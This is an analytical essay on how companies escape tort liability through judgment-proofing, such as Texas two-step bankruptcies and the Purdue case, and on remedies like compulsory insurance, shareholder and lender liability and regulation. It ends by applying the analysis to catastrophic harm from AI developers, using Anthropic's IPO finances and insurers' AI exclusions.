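Suppose the heater company has grown to $400 million in assets and faces $100 million in claims. It splits into two new companies. The first gets the claims and $10 million, and the second gets the other $390 million and promises to pay the claims. If that promise is worthless, the first company is insolvent, with only $10 million to cover $100 million in claims. If the promise is certain to be kept, the victims can still collect everything they could have collected before the split.

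Under fraudulent transfer law, some promises do not count as value. Texas law excludes an unperformed promise to "furnish support to the debtor or another person", unless the promisor makes it in the ordinary course of business. Federal bankruptcy law has a similar exclusion. At a hearing on August 6, 2026, the claimants argued that the funding agreement was such a promise, little better than an IOU. If they are right, DBMP received almost nothing in return for its predecessor's business.

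CertainTeed and Saint-Gobain replied that the agreement was an enforceable contract that gave creditors access to unlimited funds. They argued that "support" means personal care, such as looking after a sick grandmother, and that a broader meaning could make almost any commercial promise of funding legally worthless. Neifeld writes in *Critical Texas Two-Step Valuation Question in DBMP Fraudulent Transfer Suit Under Advisement* that no court had decided the question before.

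The companies seem to have the better reading of "support", because the federal exclusion covers support for the debtor or "a relative of the debtor", and companies do not have relatives. Their argument is weaker on the exclusion's purpose, which is to stop people from giving away their property in return for a promise that their creditors cannot use. DBMP's claimants have yet to receive anything from the funding agreement.

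Judge Ashley Austin Edwards ruled within two months of the hearing. According to ABI's *Funding Agreement in a Texas Two-Step Can Be Value to Counter*, she held that a funding agreement can count as value against a fraudulent transfer claim, and she called for a trial to decide whether the restructuring was a fraudulent transfer. The claimants therefore lost their argument that such an agreement is worthless as a matter of law, but the ruling does not establish that the new CertainTeed's promise was worth as much as the business DBMP gave up.

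The promise is worth only what the company behind it can pay. Maclay and colleagues point out that the solvent company can take on new debt that ranks ahead of the promise, or transfer its assets elsewhere, without telling the claimants. In the heater example, the second company could borrow $350 million against its factories and pay the cash to its owners, leaving only $40 million to honor a $100 million promise. The victims would have to sue to recover the money paid to the owners.

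Someone also has to enforce the promise. DBMP belongs to the same corporate group as the new CertainTeed, so DBMP's managers have little reason to demand money from CertainTeed. Bestwall's claimants say it has been unwilling to enforce its agreement with Georgia-Pacific and is instead demanding a trust with a fixed limit, according to Bloomberg Law. An unlimited promise is worth much less to claimants if the company will end the bankruptcy only when they accept a limit.

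The trial may not come soon. The two sides are also fighting over which internal documents the companies must hand over, and on August 31, 2026 a district judge refused to let the companies appeal the document rulings early, according to the bankruptcy tracker ElevenFlo (2026).

Companies planning a two-step therefore face a dilemma. A generous funding agreement makes the division easier to defend as fair to creditors, but in the Third Circuit it also shows that the bankrupt unit is not in distress. If the agreement provides less money, the distress is more convincing but the division looks more suspicious. LTL's second filing showed how difficult it is to write an agreement that avoids both problems.

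### Owners who want a release without filing

The members of the Sackler family who owned Purdue Pharma also sought to limit their liability through bankruptcy, though the company could not pay its debts. Purdue, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, filed for Chapter 11 in 2019. The Sacklers had taken about $11 billion out of the company in the decade or so before. Under Purdue's plan, they would have contributed up to $6 billion, and in return the court would have barred opioid lawsuits against them, even by people who objected.

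In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected Purdue's bankruptcy plan by five votes to four. The majority held that a plan cannot release people who have not filed for bankruptcy from claims like those against the Sacklers unless the claimants consent. Bankruptcy law releases a debtor that makes virtually all its assets available to its creditors, but the Sacklers had neither filed for bankruptcy nor offered nearly all their money. The dissenting justices warned that without the release, victims might end up with nothing.

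That has not happened so far. The Sacklers and Purdue negotiated a new settlement of about $7.4 billion, most of it from the family over 15 years, and a bankruptcy judge approved the plan in November 2025. Purdue's business is to pass to a new company, Knoa Pharma. Only claimants who agree to the settlement give up their right to sue the Sacklers. The larger sum suggests that the right to refuse gave claimants bargaining power, although other things may also have changed during the extra year of negotiation.

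The *Purdue* ruling threatens Johnson & Johnson's approach more than Georgia-Pacific's. The 1994 asbestos law expressly allows a court to protect some affiliates, owners and insurers of a bankrupt company that has set up a trust, and the Supreme Court treated that law as a special case. Bestwall and DBMP could still obtain permanent protection for their affiliates if enough claimants vote for their plans.

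### The case for a trust

The strongest argument for the two-step is that it can protect people who are not yet ill. A company that can pay today may not be able to pay in 2045, when someone exposed in the 1990s develops mesothelioma. Ordinary tort law doesn't require the company to save money for that person. It could pay large dividends, or separate its best business from the claims, as Kerr-McGee did. A bankruptcy trust sets money aside for future victims, and their representative takes part in the negotiations.

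A trust also treats people with similar claims alike, whereas compensation in the courts depends heavily on the state, the lawyer and the jury, as the talc verdicts show. Defenders of this use of bankruptcy argue that a single process would pay valid claims more quickly and cheaply than tens of thousands of separate lawsuits.

CertainTeed had some reason to feel the courts were treating it unfairly. According to Niemeyer and King, it paid less than $10 million a year in the 1990s, when it was a minor defendant. After the main asbestos manufacturers went bankrupt, its payments rose to an average of $80 million a year from 2002. Part of that increase probably reflects harm that other companies had caused. DBMP says it will pay every valid claim, but maintains that many claims are bogus and that the old company settled them only because trials cost more.

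The tort system can also be very slow, so a claimant who wins the right to sue may still wait a long time for a trial. About 60,000 claims were pending against CertainTeed in 2019, roughly 32,000 of them active. Some had been in state courts for more than ten years.

These are good arguments for a trust, but they don't explain why the solvent company has to stay out of bankruptcy. If Georgia-Pacific itself had filed for bankruptcy, its future victims could have had the same trust and representative. Its owner would also have had to accept court supervision and restrictions on dividends, which would have given the owner a reason to finish quickly. Defenders of the two-step reply that putting the whole company into bankruptcy could damage a healthy business and frighten its suppliers, leaving less money for everyone. That risk is real, but the two-step replaces it with a delay that falls on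 the claimants.

### What claimants have received so far

Maclay and colleagues compared what the companies spent on asbestos before and during the bankruptcies. They represent claimants, but their figures come from court findings and the monthly reports that DBMP and Aldrich Pump have to file. The table combines these figures with those in *Herlihy* for CertainTeed's earlier costs.

| Bankrupt unit | Average yearly asbestos cost before | Average yearly professional fees in bankruptcy | Paid to asbestos claimants in bankruptcy, to March 2026 |
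|---|---|---|---|
| DBMP (CertainTeed) | $80 million to claimants, plus $20–30 million in defense costs | $32.9 million | None |
| Aldrich Pump (Ingersoll-Rand and Trane) | About $100 million, including defense costs | $33.1 million | None |

The companies have cut their yearly spending by about two-thirds, entirely by not paying claimants. DBMP's bankruptcy was meant to replace wasteful litigation, but so far the money spent on it has gone only to professional fees, which are slightly higher than what CertainTeed used to spend on defending lawsuits. The comparison is a little unfair to DBMP, because a bankrupt company also pays the lawyers for the claimants' committee, which no defendant does in an ordinary lawsuit.

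Meanwhile, the companies' parents have paid large sums to their shareholders and could have afforded to compensate claimants as well. Trane Technologies, the parent of Aldrich Pump, spent about $1.8 billion on dividends and share buybacks in 2022 alone. Saint-Gobain has paid out at least €8.1 billion since 2020.

None of the two-step cases in the Fourth Circuit had been resolved by March 2026, according to Maclay and colleagues. The earlier asbestos reorganizations that RAND examined also took about six years on average, so DBMP and Aldrich Pump are not far outside the usual range, but Bestwall is. According to Law360, Bestwall's chief legal officer admitted in June 2026 that the company was exploring further bankruptcy filings but denied that it planned to abandon the case. Its claimants wanted a trustee to take over.

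Delay is worst for people with mesothelioma, few of whom live to see such a case end. Their families can continue a claim, but some states do not allow them to recover for the dead person's pain and suffering. Witnesses who remember which company's pipe was on a building site may die too. In 2021, DBMP offered to preserve the full value of pending claims even if the claimant died. That removes part of the financial harm for those claimants, but it does not give them money for medical care they need now.

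Claimants can vote down any plan. Niemeyer and King quote the bankruptcy judge, who observed that in two earlier asbestos cases, claimants opposed the company's proposal until their committee reached a deal, and then voted for it almost unanimously. This veto may be one reason the cases last so long, since claimants can block a bad offer and the company can wait for them to change their minds.

Maclay and colleagues argue that a company has a reason to stay in bankruptcy indefinitely if its legal fees cost less than paying the claims. At an interest rate of 5%, paying fees of $33 million a year forever is equivalent to paying $660 million today. If CertainTeed had expected to keep spending $100 million a year on asbestos for another 30 years, that would be equivalent to about $1.5 billion today. On these assumptions, waiting is much cheaper even if the case never ends. This comparison overstates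 the benefit of waiting, because the claims do not disappear and a court could eventually dismiss the case. Still, the company appears to be under little financial pressure to make a better offer.

The same arithmetic could weaken deterrence for companies that are far from judgment-proof. With $400 million in assets, the heater company would normally spend $3 million on better wiring, because the wiring cuts its chance of paying $100 million from 10% to 5%. But if it expects to use a two-step to delay payment by six years and settle for 20% less, the $100 million is equivalent to just under $60 million today, at 5% interest. The wiring would then save slightly less than it costs, so the company would not install it.

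The result in the example is close, and the legal fees of a long bankruptcy could easily reverse it. The asbestos two-steps also cannot have made the products more dangerous, since CertainTeed stopped selling them in the 1990s and the first two-step came in 2017. If the maneuver affects safety, it will do so by influencing companies that are now deciding how much to spend on preventing harm they expect to pay for later.

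## Which remedies make firms pay, and what do they cost?

The heater company skips $3 million of better wiring because it can lose only its $40 million in assets, even if its fires do $100 million of harm. Most proposed remedies try to put the other $60 million at stake by making the company hold more money, buy insurance or share its liability with somebody richer. Safety regulation instead lets an inspector order the better wiring before there is a fire.

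### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

A financial responsibility requirement bars a firm from a dangerous activity unless it holds enough assets, a bond or insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares two versions. Under an asset requirement, the firm must own a set amount. An insurance requirement lets the firm cover any shortfall with insurance, so a richer firm can buy less.

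An asset requirement works by keeping out the firms with the least to lose, which take the least care. It doesn't make the firms that qualify more careful. If the government requires $100 million in assets, the $40 million company must raise another $60 million or close. Closing is a good outcome if its heaters bring in a gross profit of $7 million, because without the wiring they do $10 million of expected harm. But if the gross profit is $12 million, even the badly wired heaters are worth $2 million more than the harm they do, and closing the company loses that value.

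In Shavell's model, the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the harm a company could cause. A company with $95 million already faces nearly the whole cost of a $100 million fire, so barring it from the market would prevent very little carelessness and might lose a useful product.

Insurance can do better if the insurer can check whether the company has installed the wiring. The $40 million company needs a policy for roughly $66 million to bring its cover and remaining assets up to $100 million. A fair premium is about $3.3 million with the wiring and $6.7 million without it. Including the cost of any wiring and the company's own expected losses, the total is $8 million with the wiring and $10 million without it. Those are also the costs to society, so the company installs the wiring, and it sells heaters only if they are worth more than $8 million.

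If the insurer cannot check for the wiring, the premium is the same with or without it. The wiring then protects only the roughly $33 million the company has left after paying the premium, so it is worth about $1.7 million to the owners, even less than the $2 million it would save an uninsured company. But the company still bears $10 million in expected costs, so it stops selling heaters that are worth less than that. The table shows the results, with society's expected gain or loss in brackets.

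| Rule for the $40 million company | Gross profit of $7 million | Gross profit of $12 million |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Sells without wiring (−$3 million) | Sells without wiring (+$2 million) |
| $100 million in assets | Does not sell (0) | Does not sell (0) |
| Insurance, insurer can check | Does not sell (0) | Sells with wiring (+$4 million) |
| Insurance, insurer cannot check | Does not sell (0) | Sells without wiring (+$2 million) |

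Insurance is never worse than the asset requirement for this company, but it can be for a slightly richer one. A company with $61 million and no insurance installs the wiring, which saves it $3.05 million. If it has to insure the other $39 million of harm with an insurer that cannot check whether the wiring is installed, the premium leaves it with less than $59 million to lose, and the wiring is no longer worth its cost.

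This effect is probably small unless the premium takes a large part of a firm's assets. Shavell's example of an asset requirement working better than insurance depends on a very small margin, since care costs 2.49 and saves an uninsured person 2.50. A law that requires firms to insure against the full harm, however rich they are, would be more dangerous. A company with $200 million would have none of its own money at stake in a $100 million fire, and no reason to install safer wiring if its insurer couldn't see it.

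Shavell's model concerns individuals, some of whom cannot afford the insurance premium even for a worthwhile activity. Companies can usually borrow against their expected profits, so he concludes that full compulsory insurance is desirable for them if insurers can observe how much care they take. Asset requirements also do less harm when a parent company has deliberately kept a subsidiary small, because the parent can put more money into it.

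However, Shavell thinks such requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm's victims are its own customers, because buyers already pay less for products they know are dangerous. That is reasonable only for hazards that customers can recognize and that don't injure anyone else.

The practical difficulty is choosing the amount. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) argue that no single figure suits firms of different sizes and technologies, and that regulators would tend to set it for the smallest and safest. New York's taxi companies carried the insurance that state law required, but it covered only a small part of the harm from a serious crash. Very large sums may not be insurable. An insurance executive told Hansmann and Kraakman that an ordinary corporation could buy at most $400–500 million of liability cover in 1990.

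Even a crude minimum financial requirement can remove the worst operators, as the Texas bond rule did. Hansmann and Kraakman point to American hazardous waste disposal, which in the 1970s was done by many small firms with little capital. A 1976 law required them to hold assets or insurance, and the industry shifted to fewer, larger and better-financed companies. The law also required more expensive technology, and Superfund later extended liability to some parent companies, lenders and customers, so it is hard to say how much the insurance requirement contributed.

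### Making owners pay

Hansmann and Kraakman propose ending limited liability for injury claims. Shareholders would pay any unpaid damages in proportion to their stakes. After a $100 million fire, someone who owned 1% of the heater company would owe $600,000 on top of losing their shares. Together the owners would face the whole $100 million, so they would want the wiring. In a public company, the share price would fall if managers took risks that shareholders might have to pay for.

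Proportionate liability is much milder than a rule that lets victims collect all the unpaid damages from any one owner. In Hansmann and Kraakman's example, a rich investor owns 5% of a hotel company, and a fire leaves $200 million of damages unpaid. The investor would owe $10 million under their rule and could owe all $200 million under the harsher one. Under the proportionate rule, shareholders would also not need to monitor one another's wealth, because each person's risk would depend only on their own holding. If the unpaid damages were five times a company's value, someone who had invested $5,000 in its shares would owe $25,000.

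Owners might try to sell their shares before the claims arrived. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore hold liable whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims or when managers learned that claims were very likely, whichever came first. If the company dissolved earlier without a successor, its last shareholders would be liable. This would remove much of the gain from closing a company before a latent disease appears, provided someone could still find those shareholders decades later.

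The legal scholar Joseph Grundfest objected in 1992 that the shares of dangerous companies would move to people courts cannot make pay. Some would be small investors not worth pursuing, and others would live in countries that refuse to enforce American judgments. Companies could also raise money through convertible bonds and similar securities that resemble shares but might not carry the liability.

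Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, argue that courts could treat securities as shares when a company uses them to escape liability, and that federal law could charge the cost of collection to shareholders who refuse to pay. They concede that foreign shareholders are the hardest problem. They suggest requiring companies in industries such as chemicals and drugs either to have at least 60% of their shareholders within reach of American courts or to buy a great deal of insurance.

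This reply is convincing about disguised shares but less so about foreign ones. Regulating who may own shares in every large chemical company is also a major intervention in the stock market. Hansmann and Kraakman admit that they chose the 60% figure arbitrarily.

*Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki, 2026) proposes pursuing whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act. Victims could usually do this in one lawsuit instead of thousands. Foreign controllers would have to accept the authority of American courts, and those who left a judgment unpaid could no longer do business in the United States. That threat should work on a multinational company, but less well on someone who has already taken the profits and left.

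Companies have survived without limited liability. California made shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings from 1849 to 1931, and its industry still grew. Until the 1930s, most states made bank shareholders liable for up to twice their investment. But injury claims large enough to bankrupt a public company were rare then, so this history provides little evidence about how shareholder liability affects safety.

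A narrower reform would make only parent companies liable for their subsidiaries. Grundfest's objection hardly applies to a parent, which is easy to find, usually has money and already controls the subsidiary's work. Pollution rose after *Bestfoods*, which suggests that parents respond to this kind of liability.

The rule would also need to cover partly owned subsidiaries. Hansmann and Kraakman warn that parents would otherwise sell perhaps 5% of a subsidiary's shares to the public and claim the exemption. Parents could also spin off their dangerous businesses completely, as Kerr-McGee did, so parent liability works only alongside strong fraudulent transfer law.

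### Making lenders pay

Congress could instead make a company's bank pay any damages the company cannot. The bank would then have a reason to ask about hazards such as the company's wiring, because it might owe $60 million after a fire.

Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, showed that making lenders liable for a company's accidents can backfire. A bank that cannot see how careful the company is protects itself by charging more interest. Like an insurance premium, the higher interest leaves the owners with less to lose in an accident, so they take less care. Pitchford concluded that lenders should bear only part of the harm, or that owners should have to invest a minimum amount of their own money, which is equally efficient in the model. In a reply with the same title, Pitchford (2001) accepted that the effect is weaker when creditors are wealthy and have bargaining power.

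The next question is whether real lenders can influence their borrowers. In 1990, the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia ruled that a secured lender could be liable for a Superfund clean-up if it merely had the capacity to influence how its borrower handled waste. Congress overrode this ruling in 1996 and limited liability to lenders that took part in running the business. Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, compared plants in those three states with plants elsewhere before and after the 1996 change. If Pitchford's effect dominated, pollution should have fallen once lenders faced less liability.

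On-site pollution rose by 13.7% among firms whose lenders gained protection from Superfund liability, according to the 2021 draft of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*. The increase was larger among firms with heavy debts and those close to bankruptcy, whose lenders had the most influence and the most reason to worry. Chimney emissions, which Superfund did not cover, stayed the same. In the latest version (2026), firms with protected lenders cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%, while production and employment changed little.

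Lenders facing more liability charged more, as Pitchford predicted, but their influence on borrowers seems to have had a stronger effect. They also seem to have made shorter loans, which give lenders more chances to refuse a careless borrower. The evidence comes from one group of three states and one kind of harm, but it is the only direct test of the theory, and it supports making lenders liable.

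The main drawback is that firms can get less credit. Burcat, Shorey and colleagues (1991) reported in *The Law of Environmental Lender Liability* that the threat of clean-up costs had made loans much harder to get in many industries. Bellon's finding that production barely changed suggests that the damage was limited, at least among the plants studied.

Under current law, lenders are safe from Superfund liability if they avoid certain activities at the site, according to Sive, Paget & Riesel's *Managing Lender Liability*. Like parent companies after *Bestfoods*, lenders are therefore safer if they stay out of a borrower's handling of waste.

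### Paying injured people before lenders

Another reform would pay injured people first in bankruptcy, while lenders could still lose no more than the money they lent. If the heater company owes its bank $25 million and its suppliers $5 million, people hurt in a $100 million fire now collect about $14 million. If their claims came first, they would collect the full $40 million, and the bank and the suppliers would get nothing.

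Loans to dangerous businesses would become more expensive. If a company had a 10% chance of fire in a year and the bank could recover nothing afterwards, the bank would have to add about 11 percentage points to the interest rate. If the company installed the better wiring, about 5 points would be enough. The bank would therefore have a reason to inspect the wiring and offer a lower rate for better wiring.

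But a higher rank doesn't give the company more money. The owners, the bank and the suppliers can still lose only $40 million between them, so the wiring saves them $2 million in total but costs $3 million. This reform can stop debt from making a company more judgment-proof, but it doesn't make a small company pay for large harm.

The rule also puts risk on people who can't easily judge it. A firm that sells cardboard boxes to the company has no idea how safe the company's heaters are. Large lenders could avoid the rule by leasing machines to the company instead of lending it the money to buy them, unless the law treated such leases as loans.

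Hansmann and Kraakman would rank injured people below all lenders and suppliers, but let them collect from shareholders whatever the firm cannot pay. The ranking makes sense only with that shareholder liability, because if limited liability stayed in place, victims would be worse off than they are now.

Che and Spier, who found that owners take less care when lenders rank behind victims, prefer a compromise. A company could give lenders first claim up to a fixed limit, and any borrowing beyond that would rank behind victims. This protects an ordinary loan for a factory and discourages the extra loans owners use to take cash out. Someone would have to set the limit for each kind of business, a difficulty regulators also face with compulsory insurance.

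No country's experience cleanly tests priority for product-injury claims. The closest evidence comes from the *Apex Oil* ruling, after which heavy polluters near bankruptcy paid more to borrow but polluted less.

### When the shop has to pay for the maker

Product liability law already lets injured people recover from someone other than the manufacturer. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), the California Supreme Court held a car dealer strictly liable for a defective car it had sold. The court reasoned that retailers are part of the business of getting goods to the public and may be the only party an injured person can reach. Most American states came to apply strict liability to any commercial seller of a defective product. A retailer that pays can try to recover from the manufacturer, but it bears the loss if the manufacturer has nothing left.

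Suppose a large chain sells all the heaters and must pay the $60 million that their maker cannot. The better wiring cuts the chain's expected liability from $6 million to $3 million, so the chain would pay up to $3 million more for the safer heaters. That amount plus the maker's own $2 million saving more than covers the wiring's $3 million cost. The chain can test a sample much more easily than a customer can, and it must also count the harm to neighbors and guests.

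The objection is that this punishes shops that did nothing wrong. A corner hardware store cannot test wiring, and lawyers may sue it only to have the manufacturer take over the case. Many states have therefore passed laws that protect sellers who were not at fault, but several of them restore the seller's liability when the manufacturer cannot pay:

- In Texas, a seller can be liable if the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction.
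- In Washington, it is enough that the injured person would very probably be unable to enforce a judgment against any manufacturer.
- In Minnesota, a judge who has dismissed the seller can bring it back into the case if the manufacturer cannot satisfy the judgment.
- In Tennessee, the insolvency exception applies only if a court has declared the manufacturer insolvent.

These laws put the cost on retailers only when the manufacturer is judgment-proof, which seems a sensible compromise. Retailers can protect themselves by buying from manufacturers with enough assets or by asking for proof of insurance, and in doing so they enforce a private financial responsibility requirement. Washington's test fits the problem better than Tennessee's, because a company can run out of money without any judge declaring it insolvent.

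Online marketplaces have created a gap in product liability because many of their products come from small foreign sellers who are hard to sue. A California appeals court held in 2020 that Amazon could be strictly liable for a defective battery that another company sold through its site. The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in a 2021 case over a remote control whose battery injured a child, because Amazon had never owned the product.

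The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, gives victims more companies to sue but doesn't guarantee that they will be paid. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable too. A shop is generally liable only if it fails to name its supplier or a responsible company in the EU within a month of a request, so it can avoid liability by naming a manufacturer that has no money.

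Article 8 of the directive allows member states to compensate victims who get nothing because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. Member states may use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones, preferably without public money, but they don't have to do either. The directive also doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance. It gives people with slow-developing injuries up to 25 years to sue instead of the usual ten, but the extra time helps little if the manufacturer closed after twelve years.

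### Regulating safety before anyone is hurt

An injurer's inability to pay damages is a standard argument for safety regulation. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) lists it alongside the chance that the injurer will never be sued, for example because the harm takes decades to appear.

A fine for breaking a rule can be much smaller than the harm from an accident, so even a poor company can pay it. The $40 million company gains only $1 million by skipping the wiring. If inspectors check one company in ten, a fine of a little over $10 million makes skipping it unprofitable on average. The company can pay that, although it could never pay $100 million.

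To set the rule, regulators need to know what the wiring costs, how many fires it prevents and how much harm those fires would do. If the wiring cost $6 million, requiring it would waste money, because it prevents only $5 million of expected harm. Manufacturers usually know these things better than officials do, especially when a product is new. Asbestos companies knew about their products' dangers long before the government acted.

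Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, add that American regulators are underpaid compared with people in the industries they supervise and often face political pressure to be lenient. This is a serious objection to relying on regulation alone, but less so for simple precautions in familiar industries, where an inspector can see, for example, whether a tanker has two hulls.

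Regulation also leaves part of the judgment-proof problem unsolved. Once the heater company has installed the wiring, it expects to pay only $5 million for care and damages, so it sells heaters that bring in $7 million and cost society $8 million. To correct that, the government would have to ban the heaters, tax them or make someone pay for the remaining harm.

### Harm that no company could cover

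The harm from some accidents could exceed any company's assets and any insurer's capacity. Viscusi and Zeckhauser propose a two-part system for activities such as deepwater drilling. One company, normally the operator, would be strictly liable for all the harm and would have to show that it could pay for a very large accident. They suggest using the cost of the worst accident so far as a starting point for that amount. For drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, this would be $20 billion, the size of the fund that BP set up after its 2010 spill. The liable company would also pay a tax equal to the expected harm beyond its proven resources.

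If the heater company had to pay such a tax, it would owe $6 million a year without the wiring and $3 million with it. The wiring would also save it $2 million in expected damages, so it would be worth $5 million to the company, the same as its value to society. The tax must depend on the wiring, because a flat charge on every heater company would not make any of them safer.

To set the tax, someone has to estimate the chance of a disaster that may never have happened. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest letting insurers or rival companies bid to cover 5% of the excess harm and using the lowest bid to set the tax. For the heater company with good wiring, a fair bid would be $150,000, which implies a total charge of $3 million. But the bidders can be judgment-proof too. A company that could never pay 5% of a trillion-dollar disaster would bid too little, making the tax too low.

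The high threshold could also exclude small drilling companies that are more efficient than large ones. Viscusi and Zeckhauser accept this because letting in companies with little to lose would weaken the incentive to be safe.

The United States has used a different system for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress extended in 2024 until the end of 2065. Payment for an accident at a large reactor comes in layers.

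| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The plant's private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Pooled payments | The owners of all large reactors, after the accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor |
| Total, which is also the cap on liability | | A little over $16 billion |
| Anything above the cap | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The pool solves part of the judgment-proof problem by combining the assets of the whole industry. Owners pay most of the money only after an accident, so they don't have to keep billions of dollars idle. Victims might have to wait, because an owner doesn't have to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in any year. Some reactors belong to limited liability companies with few other assets, and an owner could fail before it finishes paying.

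The incentives are weaker than the total suggests. After a $16 billion accident, the owner of the damaged reactor would pay only about 1% of the compensation. It would also lose a plant worth billions of dollars, which is probably the greater deterrent. Owners have good reason to watch one another, because each would have to contribute. The industry does run its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but founded it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so fear of stricter regulation may explain it better than the pool does.

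The Act also covers suppliers and designers, so a company that makes a faulty valve is largely safe from claims by people living near the plant. Victims therefore don't have to work out who was to blame, but how careful suppliers are depends on regulation and their contracts with plant owners.

The strongest criticism is that the cap is a subsidy. Neither the industry nor its insurers pay for the part of the risk above $16 billion, so nuclear power looks cheaper than it is. Supporters reply that nobody would have built the plants without a cap, and that victims of an uncapped company could collect only its assets anyway. That reply is persuasive for a single utility worth $5 billion, whose neighbors are clearly better off with the pool. But it doesn't justify exempting the industry from a yearly charge for the risk above the cap, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser's tax would require.

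No accident has been large enough to draw on the pool. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, well within the first layer. In 2023, the Japanese government estimated that compensation alone for the Fukushima accident would reach about ¥9 trillion, or roughly $60 billion. An American accident on that scale would use up the insurance and the pool and leave more than $40 billion uncovered. The Act commits Congress to consider a plan for full compensation, but victims could not sue to make Congress pay.

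## Could liability deter AI developers from catastrophic harm?

AI developers are companies that train AI models, while deployers use someone else's model in their own products. Either could become judgment-proof by contributing to a disaster, for example if someone used a model to make a biological weapon or shut down a country's payment system. No AI system has yet caused harm on that scale, so arguments for or against liability rest mostly on theory and evidence from other industries.

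### When a developer can pay and when it cannot

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion faces strict liability, and its model has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster. If the disaster would do $50 billion of harm, the developer can pay for all of it and has as much reason as society to prevent it. If it would do $5 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $50 billion a year, but the developer's expected payment is at most $5 billion a year because it cannot lose more than it is worth.

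The table adds a small deployer with $5 million. The last two columns show what society and the firm would each gain from a safety measure that halves the chance of disaster.

| Firm | Harm | Expected harm | Firm's expected payment | Society's gain | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer worth $500 billion | $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| Developer worth $500 billion | $5 trillion | $50 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion | $2.5 billion |
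| Deployer worth $5 million | $50 billion | $500 million | $50,000 | $250 million | $25,000 |

When the harm is $5 trillion, the developer skips the measure if it costs more than $2.5 billion, even though society would gain from it at any cost below $25 billion. A safety measure can cost that much if it delays a product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors that holding back a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

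A negligence rule would help somewhat, because a developer that took the required care would owe nothing. It would spend up to $5 billion to meet the standard, which is still far below $25 billion. A court would also have to decide which precautions an unfamiliar technology needs.

The developer also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller unless the harm would fall below what the developer is worth. Suppose a monitoring system would shut down a misbehaving model sooner and reduce the harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion. Expected harm would fall by $40 billion a year, but the developer would save nothing, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

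If a disaster leaves no courts or no survivors, the developer pays nothing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The developer's owners and managers would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful even without liability. But they might still accept a small risk to their own lives in return for a fortune, while exposing everyone else to the same risk without that reward. Making shareholders or lenders liable would not help, since nobody could collect from them either.

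### What leading developers could pay

Anthropic disclosed its finances when it went public in November 2026, raising roughly $81 billion (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). Even if victims could collect that full amount, Anthropic would be judgment-proof for 70% of a $5 trillion harm.

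Victims of a disaster could not collect nearly as much as a company's market value, because that value depends mainly on the profits investors expect, and the disaster would wipe out many of those profits. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale. Adding the sale proceeds gives about $200 billion, or less if existing shareholders sold some of the shares. With only that $200 billion to pay damages, Anthropic would be 96% judgment-proof against $5 trillion of harm.

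Anthropic's earnings would add little to the money available for damages. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and operating expenses of about $17 billion in the first half of 2026. Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from changes in the accounting value of its financing rather than from cash spending.

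Victims might also have to share the cash with Anthropic's suppliers. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity, and Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion. Suppose a disaster did $500 billion of harm, and a bankrupt developer had $200 billion in cash and owed suppliers $441 billion. If the suppliers could claim the full amount and ranked equally with the victims, the victims would get about $106 billion, or 21 cents on the dollar. This estimate is pessimistic, because suppliers could rent the capacity to someone else and would probably claim much less. The developer's models might also be worth something after the disaster.

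The $1.5 trillion is more relevant to deterrence than to compensation. Shareholders lose the value of their shares after a disaster even if victims cannot collect it, so they have more reason to want safety than the cash figure suggests. However, they would lose much of that value even if nobody sued.

Google and Meta can fund AI from their advertising revenue, so they could pay compensation for more harm than a company that only sells AI. But if the AI work belonged to a separate subsidiary, limited liability could prevent victims from collecting from the parent company.

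### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance could increase what a developer can pay, but insurers have been cutting back their cover for AI. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading through general liability and professional policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

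Many other policies do not mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this could lead to disputes over cyber, professional and third-party claims. A deployer might therefore find out only after an accident whether it is covered.

Insurers have little claims history for pricing AI risk. Many businesses also use the same few models, so one flaw could cause thousands of claims at once. Those claims would be harder to cover than house fires, which mostly happen independently and can be paid for with premiums from houses that did not burn.

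Some insurers sell AI policies. The German company Munich Re has covered the performance of AI products since 2018, for example by paying out if a fraud detector misses more fraud than its maker promised. This cover is useful to the customer, but it is very different from insurance against a catastrophe.

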